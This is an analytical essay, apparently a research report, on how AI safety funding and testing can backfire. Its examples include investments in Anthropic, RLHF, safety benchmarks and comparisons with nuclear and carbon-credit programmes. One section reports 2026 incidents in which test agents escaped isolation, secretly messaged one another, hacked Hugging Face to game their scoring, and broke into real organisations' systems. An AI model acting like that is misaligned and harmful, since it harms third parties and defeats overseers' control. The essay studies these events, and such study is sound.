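The investors' case is that an AI company run by cautious people could do safety research on powerful models and set an example for its rivals. Anthropic gave them some evidence for this in 2022, when it held back a working version of its chatbot, Claude, while it studied the model's safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT first. The opposing case is that the investors paid for another competitor, which gave every other company a reason to move faster. Tallinn himself told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he was glad to have a safety-focused company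 but that it was also a form of proliferation.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic would have existed without these investors. Its founders had led some of OpenAI's best-known work, and in 2023 Amazon and Google together promised it up to $6 billion, so ordinary investors might have backed it in 2021, perhaps with more pressure to sell products early. If so, the safety-minded money affected the terms on which Anthropic started more than it affected the number of companies in the race.

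These investments have also tied AI safety funding to the finances of an AI company. Early investors can give away their profits, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. That could pay for a great deal of safety work, but it also means some future grant-makers will be richer if Anthropic grows quickly. This is awkward for any grantee who wants to argue that the company should slow down.

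### Safety budgets and company budgets

Nobody publishes a full account of spending on AI safety. Informal tallies put philanthropic funding at a little over $100 million a year in the mid-2020s. Governments have since made larger commitments. In October 2026, Canada and Germany promised more than $200 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to design AI that is safe from the start.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta said early in 2026 that together they planned to spend roughly $500 billion that year on data centres, chips and other capital equipment. That is about 2,500 times the promise to LawZero, which may cover several years. The comparison is crude, because some of the equipment is for ordinary computing and the companies also employ safety researchers whose budgets they don't disclose. But even if the real ratio were ten times smaller, safety donors could hardly speed up AI now just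 by adding money. If their funding has advanced capabilities, it probably did so because it came early, when the companies were small, or because it produced ideas and people that the companies could use.

AI companies' own safety commitments can also shrink as a share of their budgets as those budgets grow. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over four years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing at least fourfold a year. If OpenAI's total grew fourfold a year, it would be 256 times larger after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of it. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said it had at times struggled to get enough computing power.

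### Training on human feedback

The most disputed product of AI safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't make it good at answering questions. Developers then improve it in three steps:

1. People see two of the model's answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns from these choices to give each answer a score that predicts what people would prefer.
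3. The language model practises, adjusting itself to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is usually calculated as 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

Christiano, Amodei, Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without writing down a definition of a good backflip. This appealed to safety researchers because people can't specify everything they want from a powerful AI system, but may recognise it when they see it.

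The method was also good for business. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose release that November started a rush of investment in chatbots.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI with human wishes was to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He argued that researchers needed to get the basic version working before they could study where it fails, for example when a model does things that people can't evaluate. He did not claim that every improvement in RLHF made AI safer.

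He also argued that RLHF had contributed little to the industry's revenue. Developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers, and he expected companies to adopt RLHF on their own as it became more valuable. He thought holding the method back might even have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what their models could do and then advanced suddenly when they found out.

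One reader, commenting under the post, was baffled that it made the claim about revenue so soon after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF.

The comment's $10 billion figure is a guess based on treating RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. But ChatGPT also used a newer underlying model and was free to anyone with a web browser. OpenAI had been selling access to models trained with human feedback since January 2022, and they caused no comparable excitement. On the other hand, Christiano was assessing the value of his own research, and his claim that RLHF barely mattered commercially looks less convincing after the success of chatbots trained with it. RLHF probably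 helped make ChatGPT popular, but nobody can say how much of the boom it caused.

Another comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done "this or something else equally good" without the safety researchers' work. It added that if companies had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that some cruder technique worked just as well.

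This is a good reply to the charge of causing the boom, but it also weakens the case for the research. If other people would have developed RLHF a year later, safety researchers brought forward both the harm and the benefit by only a year. Christiano's better argument is that they learned from the extra year, but the value of what they learned depends on whether it helped to solve harder problems, which are still open. Models trained with RLHF can learn to please their raters instead of telling the truth.

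### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A funder who wants to avoid paying for capabilities work needs a way to recognise it. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, tested whether AI safety benchmarks could help. The researchers gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

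Scores on many AI safety tests closely tracked models' general capability and rose with the amount of computing power used in training. These included tests of moral knowledge and of resistance to common misconceptions, so a company could expect better results on them simply by building a bigger model. Other tests, including some of bias and of the tendency to flatter users, showed no such pattern.

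If ordinary progress would have raised a benchmark score anyway, a grant to raise it adds little safety and may also add some capability. A high correlation with capability doesn't show that work on the benchmark speeds up AI. The benchmark may also still measure something worthwhile, since a more capable model may be less likely to repeat a popular myth.

In 2025, Ren and several of the same colleagues published MASK, a benchmark that first measures what a model believes and then gives it a reason to say something else. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. An older truthfulness test that mixed accuracy with honesty could have recorded the gain in accuracy as a gain in honesty. The finding supports the 2024 argument that researchers can separate safety from general capability if they design tests to do so.

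### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Epoch AI, the group whose growth estimate appears above, has received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. It publishes data on computing power, training costs and the pace of AI progress. Policymakers and people worried about risk use this work, but so do companies deciding what to build.

In April 2025 three people who had worked at Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize. It planned to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn to do jobs, with the eventual aim of automating all work. The founders put the potential market at roughly $60 trillion a year, the total the world pays in wages. Several donors and researchers in AI safety were angry that people from a group they had supported were now trying to speed up AI.

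It was the second such dispute that year. In January, Epoch had admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this.

The founders' careers are documented, but it is an inference that safety grants made Mechanize possible. The inference is reasonable, since the three men built their reputations and knowledge of the field at Epoch. The founders could answer that they never shared their critics' level of concern about AI, so nobody had diverted them from safety work. They have also argued that economic forces make full automation more or less inevitable. Other companies were already selling similar training environments to AI developers, so Mechanize alone probably did not change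 the pace of progress much.

A funder could not easily have prevented this, because grant agreements can restrict how an organisation spends its money but not what its staff do after they leave. The funder could have asked in advance who would find the research most useful. For good data on AI progress, that group would have included AI companies.

### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

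AI companies have long argued that safety research needs access to the most powerful models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. If this is right, an organisation that refuses to build such models will always be studying the dangers of older ones. But any company can also use the argument as a respectable reason to build the next model.

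In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with getting the next model ready to ship. He admitted that people inside have vastly more information and resources than the public. He has a stake in this, since he founded LawZero and invited his readers to join its side.

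In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a similar warning, describing an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among people who thought the race would happen with or without them.

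Earlier resignations had brought similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their decision to stay suggests that people can share Bengio's fears and disagree about his remedy.

The disagreement is about what happens when a worried researcher leaves a company. The company might hire someone less concerned, or do less safety work. It might also find it harder to recruit, or to persuade governments that it is taking care. Nobody has measured any of these effects. The case for staying is probably strongest for people whose research requires unreleased models, and weak for those who mostly make products more reliable, because the company would pay for that work anyway.

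Outsiders can sometimes get access to an AI company without joining it. They have more freedom than employees but still depend on the company's cooperation. After the Hugging Face incident described below, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, work at its offices for six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand detailed records of what its AI agents had done, and METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. But OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators also worried that if they were too harsh, other companies might not invite outsiders in.

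### Safety tests that caused harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the models, acting as autonomous agents, got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

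According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set because of an error in the test. They looked for other ways to get a passing score, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI tools to read much of the evidence, and their data was missing some activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the problems behind the incident.

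The break-in and its connection to the test are well documented, but whether safety work caused it depends partly on what counts as safety work. OpenAI says such evaluations help make its models safer, but a company can also use a measure of hacking ability to improve that ability. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the test conditions created a danger that ordinary customers would not have caused. But criminals who stole the model would not leave its safeguards on, so a test with them on would be a poor measure of the danger from a stolen model.

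OpenAI had already found agents communicating in unexpected ways outside this test in May. Similar behaviour might eventually have caused harm during training or ordinary work, perhaps with nobody watching.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. After a fourth case came to light, the company searched 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found nothing else as serious. In all four cases the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it internet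 access. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for danger, ran a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's normal safeguards against hacking turned off. It deliberately allowed internet access, as was its usual practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is the clearest case in which protective funding led to harm through testing, because taxpayers fund the institute specifically to reduce the risks of AI. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

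Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases on 9 October. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around limits on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. These are Anthropic's own judgements, and it withheld some details to protect the organisations affected. Some of the cases came from everyday use, so testing can't explain all of them.

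The incidents also led the companies to slow some of their work. OpenAI paused two weeks of training for models it planned to release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefly paused some training too. Anthropic also built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action takes effect and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If these changes prevent a worse accident, the tests may have done more good than harm, although they were a damaging way for the companies to learn that their test environments were insecure.

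Some of the precautions have drawbacks. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites, but a model may behave differently without the web than it would for customers who give it web access. Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. During such a pause, independent testers have less chance to find a dangerous ability before the model is released.

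## What the cases share, and where the comparison with AI fails

The table below lists the precedents from other fields. The fourth column rates the evidence that the funding itself enlarged the danger, and the last column shows the effect on total expected harm.

| Case | Purpose | How the danger grew | Evidence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace | Reduce the risk of nuclear war, win allies | Reactors, materials and training reached more countries | Strong for India, mixed for recipients in general | Unclear |
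| American biodefence laboratories | Treatments and tests for germ weapons | More laboratories held dangerous germs | Strong for the number of laboratories, weak for total risk | Unclear, good so far |
| Research on dangerous viruses | Warn of pandemics and prepare for them | New viruses, and published knowledge about them | Strong for the new knowledge, very weak for the chance of disaster | Unclear |
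| UN carbon credits for HFC-23 | Cut emissions cheaply | Factories made extra gas to destroy | Strong for a few factories | Unclear, possibly better |
| Carbon credits for Russian factories | Cut emissions cheaply | The same, with no effective limit | Fairly strong | Probably worse |
| Car safety rules | Fewer road deaths | Some drivers took more risks | Moderate, for a small effect | Better |
| Levees | Fewer floods | People built behind them | Moderate | Better around existing cities, unclear on empty land |
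| Firefighting | Fewer fires | Fuel built up in some forests | Strong for dry pine forests, weak for shrubland | Unclear |
| Soviet missiles and bombers | Destroy weapons | Aid may have freed money for new ones | Weak | Better |
| Soviet weapons scientists and germ collections | Keep skills and germs from spreading | Grants sustained weapons institutes and trained new scientists | Moderate | Unclear |

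The Russian credits are the only case in which the money probably did more harm than good, though it increased some danger in most of the others. Five conditions recur across the cases, and all of them apply to AI safety funding to some degree.

### Protective and dangerous work use the same skills

Civilian reactor training also serves weapons programmes, and the flu researchers had to make a dangerous virus to study it. But protection can backfire even when the protective work has little or no overlap with the work that creates the danger. An incinerator can't make HFC-23, a levee can't be used as a weapon, and the missile work had almost no overlap.

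In AI, the overlap between safety research and capabilities research is large. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes two ways safety research can make AI more powerful. Some kinds of safety are also capabilities, because a system that reliably does what its users want is more useful to them. And a system that learns human preferences from examples may need a very good model of human psychology, which has many other uses.

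The overlap also varies between projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the side effect a "capabilities externality" and say that some work can advance with little of it, for example anomaly detection, in which a model flags unusual inputs. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities and leave general progress to others.

Biologists have long experience of judging such research. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) applies their category of "dual use research of concern" to language models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to examine what a biological AI model can do instead of checking it against a list of pathogens, because lists miss new threats and can create a false sense of security. A funder that approves grants by topic has a similar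 problem, because two projects on the same topic can have very different side effects. It would do better to estimate how much each project would add to what AI systems can do, and how much to their safety, beyond what other people would have done anyway.

### Nobody adds up the total risk

The American laboratories are the clearest example of a danger that wasn't measured as a whole. In 2009 GAO recommended that one body assess their combined risk, and it now lists that recommendation as closed and "not implemented". Officials also don't usually track how many homes stand behind each levee. By contrast, governments count road deaths every year, so economists could test Peltzman's claim. The UN's detailed records from the HFC-23 factories didn't prevent the problem there, but they let outsiders find it within a few years.

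No public body appears to have the job of estimating the combined risk from all AI developers. Companies and outside testers mostly assess one model at a time, which can be misleading. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When another company joins, each company may put a smaller share of its computing power into making AI more capable, yet the total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated. Someone who assessed the companies separately could mistake the smaller shares for progress.

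*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* argues that biology is much better organised than AI, with clear safety standards and known bodies to receive reports. This is true of disease reporting, but it overstates the quality of laboratory oversight, given what GAO found. The contrast has also narrowed a little. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits, though Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

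For a funder, the question is: if this grant made one project safer but raised the total risk, who would notice?

### The recipient gains from a larger hazard

The HFC-23 factories earned more by making more of the gas. Towns behind levees collect more property tax as they grow, and universities with new laboratories could win more research grants. The seat belt case is different because a driver may enjoy speed but gains nothing from a crash. Russia also did not profit from having more missiles to scrap.

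Most AI safety charities don't earn money when AI becomes more powerful. They may attract more donations when AI looks more frightening, but they can't produce danger on demand as the factories could. AI companies do profit from more capable systems, so a grant to a company needs more scrutiny than a grant to a charity.

The funders' own interests are a newer problem. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, in addition to its co-founders' pledges. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimated that $40 billion a year for all causes depended on these listings. Stan also notes that Coefficient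 Giving funds Redwood Research, which took part in the outside investigation of OpenAI and runs on a $36 million grant.

Anthropic has since listed its shares, so this money now depends on their price. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. A fund with $1 billion, half of it in AI shares, would lose $400 million in such a crash. Rules that slowed AI development could cause a smaller fall, so a funder who successfully backed them might lose money. The World Bank had a similar conflict of interest when it defended HFC-23 projects whose credits one of its funds had agreed to buy.

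One partial remedy is to promise the gains to another cause. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of these gains will pay for mosquito nets. Coefficient Giving's safety budget would then depend less on AI profits, though the funder would still have a reason to want the shares to rise. So a funder should ask whether it or its grantee would be poorer if AI development slowed down.

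### Success means activity

PREDICT's teams counted new viruses and the Forest Service counts treated acres, but both numbers can rise without anyone becoming safer. The carbon market counted tonnes of gas destroyed, which went up when factories made more gas. The number of missile silos destroyed is a much better measure, because a treaty limited how many Russia could have. The number of road deaths is better still, because it measures the harm directly.

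AI safety has no such figure, because the worst outcomes haven't happened. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* adds that germs attack human bodies, while AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, markets or politics, which makes it harder to define a reduction in the danger. Funders therefore tend to rely on papers, trained researchers and benchmark scores.

*Safetywashing* shows how misleading safety benchmark scores can be. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of how well chatbots' answers match what people want, had a 79% correlation with general capability. For comparison, students' mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance tests, which are meant to measure much the same thing, have an 82% correlation. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are probably out of date. But Ren and his colleagues also found it hard to predict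 which safety benchmarks would track capability, so a funder can't rely on a plausible argument that a test measures safety.

The useful question here is about failure: what result would convince us that this grant had not reduced the danger?

### The harm comes late or falls on others

The harm in these cases can come long after the funded work or far away from it. India tested its nuclear device 19 years after the United States first sold it heavy water. Danger builds up behind levees and in some forests for even longer, and a virus that escaped from a laboratory could kill people on another continent. The HFC-23 credits fit this pattern less well, because the extra gas was discovered soon enough for the UN to change its rules.

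AI companies put other people at risk when they speed up. In Gan's main example, three companies race to take AI from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each company counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on capability research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

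The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model can't show how dangerous AI is. It is more useful for comparing remedies:

- If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%.
- If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the risk would fall much less than under a common limit.

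In Gan's analysis, racing is riskier than a common limit. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference to competition for the lead and the rest to companies ignoring the risk they impose on others. These shares assume that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 25%, competition would account for 44%.

Unlike the officials who approve levees, AI developers could themselves be harmed by a catastrophe, perhaps soon. That risk should make them more careful, but in Gan's model it isn't enough to stop the race. A funder might ask who would suffer if a project went wrong, and how long it would take to find out.

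### Donors are small beside AI companies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. These works often note that AI is software, that it changes quickly, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because a difference can show why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

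For funders, the most important difference is who pays. The US government paid for most of the new biodefence research and built or subsidised many of the laboratories. AI safety donors provide a far smaller share of the money in AI. James (2026) reports in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* that Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than 2,000 times Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Money alone therefore gives these donors little power to speed up AI or to make it safer.

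The reply is that donors have influence through people, ideas and reputation, especially when they help to start a company. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each new firm leads the others to spend more on speed and less on safety. A newcomer could therefore make the race worse even if it were safer than its rivals.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effects of subsidising one developer's computing power. Developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, better performance raises the chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. A subsidy usually reduces the risk if the developer takes safety much more seriously than its competitors, but often increases it if the developer takes safety only somewhat more seriously, because the competition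 becomes more intense. A very large subsidy to any one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety, but no charity could pay for a subsidy that large now. On this model, whether the early investments in Anthropic reduced risk depends partly on how much more careful Anthropic was than OpenAI, which nobody has measured.

Donors may not stay small, either. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could support $37 billion to $100 billion of philanthropic spending a year. Most of that would go to other causes, but 1% of the lower figure would be $370 million, more than three times what philanthropists have recently spent on AI safety each year.

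### AI has no fixed stock to dismantle

The most successful precedent, the destruction of Soviet missile silos, is the hardest to copy for AI. American contractors could count the silos and destroy them one by one, but there is no fixed number of AI models, and a company that deletes one can train another. Paying AI companies to shelve dangerous models might even repeat the mistake of the HFC-23 credits by giving the companies a reason to train more of them.

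Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to a stock. Hatz describes research arguing that governments could control advanced chips more easily than software, because chips are physical and have a concentrated supply chain. One of the reviewed works argues that inspectors could verify compliance with limits on AI about as well as they have with nuclear arms treaties, if they focus on hardware and develop the methods in time.

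Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal modelled on Eisenhower's programme, participating countries would share AI's benefits, regulate the most powerful systems at home and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. This is stricter than the original, which sent heavy water to India without inspections. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them would do much less good once somebody had released a powerful trained model.

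### Some safety methods need powerful models

Powerful AI models exist only because companies build them, and researchers can test some safety methods only on such models. This is an argument for funding work inside AI companies or in cooperation with them. It also weakens the comparison with the H5N1 experiments, because a ban on those would have left flu researchers with plenty of natural viruses to study.

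Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities and then use the results. They also anticipate the argument that a team with especially pure motives must build strong AI before anyone else does. Waiting is easier now that companies sell access to very capable models, but it doesn't help with dangers that appear first in unreleased ones. Safety researchers' need for powerful models is therefore a much better argument for giving them access to existing models than for building another one.

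Some safety researchers create dangerous traits on purpose, for example by training a model to see how close it is to a harmful ability. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks whether people should view some AI safety research the way they view gain-of-function experiments on germs. The answer probably depends on how strong the model is and who can get a copy. Researchers can often start with a model too weak to do much harm, but a flu team that needed to know whether a deadly virus could spread through the air did not have that option.

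### Software copies cheaply

Copying an AI model costs very little, whereas a second nuclear reactor costs almost as much as the first. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the numbers learned in training. A small grant that produced a useful technique could therefore affect every developer. Secrecy offers limited protection. Hatz cites a history of the Manhattan Project which concludes that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would not keep the key ideas in AI from leaking.

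Safety techniques are also easy to copy, so one good method could protect everyone if companies chose to adopt it. The blog post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt costly safeguards, and that they will then fall behind, leaving a reckless company in the lead.

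By the post's own account, its weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down. A safeguard that makes a product more reliable can help the company that adopts it, as training on human feedback did. But companies have much less reason to copy a safeguard that only costs them money. When safety research is easy to copy, companies will therefore tend to adopt the commercially useful part first, which is also the part most likely to advance capabilities.

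Gan finds one situation in which copying would reduce the danger. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of a common limit. Gan adds that actual publication falls short of this because it comes late, omits some research and also helps foreign rivals.

### Whether AI companies have caution to lose

Seat belts did not make most drivers reckless, but AI developers might respond differently to better protection. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) presents a simple model of one AI company. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where C is the capability of the system the company deploys and S is the amount of safety work others have done. The company's expected benefit is that chance multiplied by (C + k), where k is how much it prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S −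 k, or zero if S is smaller than k.

The table shows the results if k is 1 and the company gains nothing by raising C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability deployed (C) | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 12 | 3 | 78% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

At first, safety work increases the danger because the company deploys systems it would otherwise have been afraid to deploy. Once the company is deploying as much as it can, further safety work only helps. Other formulas would give different numbers, but in general protection backfires most easily when fear is holding people back.

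Trammell thought in 2024 that safety concerns were not yet restraining AI companies much but might later. A reader replied that companies might never show much restraint, in which case safety work would be straightforwardly good. The reader also thought that much safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which should make reckless decisions less likely.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* applies similar reasoning to competing companies. Competition can lead them to offset the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough by taking more risks, much as racing drivers offset more of the benefit of a safety improvement than commuters do. But the group considers an increase in total risk "highly unlikely" in practice, because it requires two restrictive assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the incidents of July 2026, so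 they now have at least a little caution that they could give up. That makes some offset more likely than it was in 2024, but a complete one still looks doubtful.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Most of the cases in the table were chosen because critics accused the programme of backfiring. Soviet weapons destruction is the only one chosen because it didn't backfire. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often protective funding enlarges a danger.

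Crime prevention gives a better idea of how often programmes do harm, at least in one field, because researchers have collected its successes and failures together. Of 574 controlled studies of programmes for individuals, such as boot camps and drug courts, 22 (about 4%) found a harmful effect. Other programmes concentrate on high-crime places. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of these and found no substantial displacement of crime to nearby areas. Most of the programmes reduced crime.

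Even if protective programmes rarely backfire, the list of backfires can be long. If 40 of 1,000 programmes backfire, and people remember half of those but only 1% of the other 960, they will remember 20 backfires and about 10 other programmes. Two-thirds of the well-known cases will then be backfires.

The same bias affects the five conditions. Some of them also occur in successful programmes. Vaccine researchers work with dangerous germs, and plenty of successful charities report how much they did instead of how much good it achieved. We can't tell whether a condition predicts failure without knowing how common it is among successes, and one successful programme is too few to show that.

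Some backfires also go unnoticed, especially when the harm is rare or takes decades to appear. Researchers can usually see within a few years whether a boot camp has reduced offending, but they may never learn whether a grant changed the chance of a pandemic or an AI catastrophe. Funders therefore can't apply the 4% rate from crime prevention to AI safety, where nobody has made a comparable count of grants and their results.
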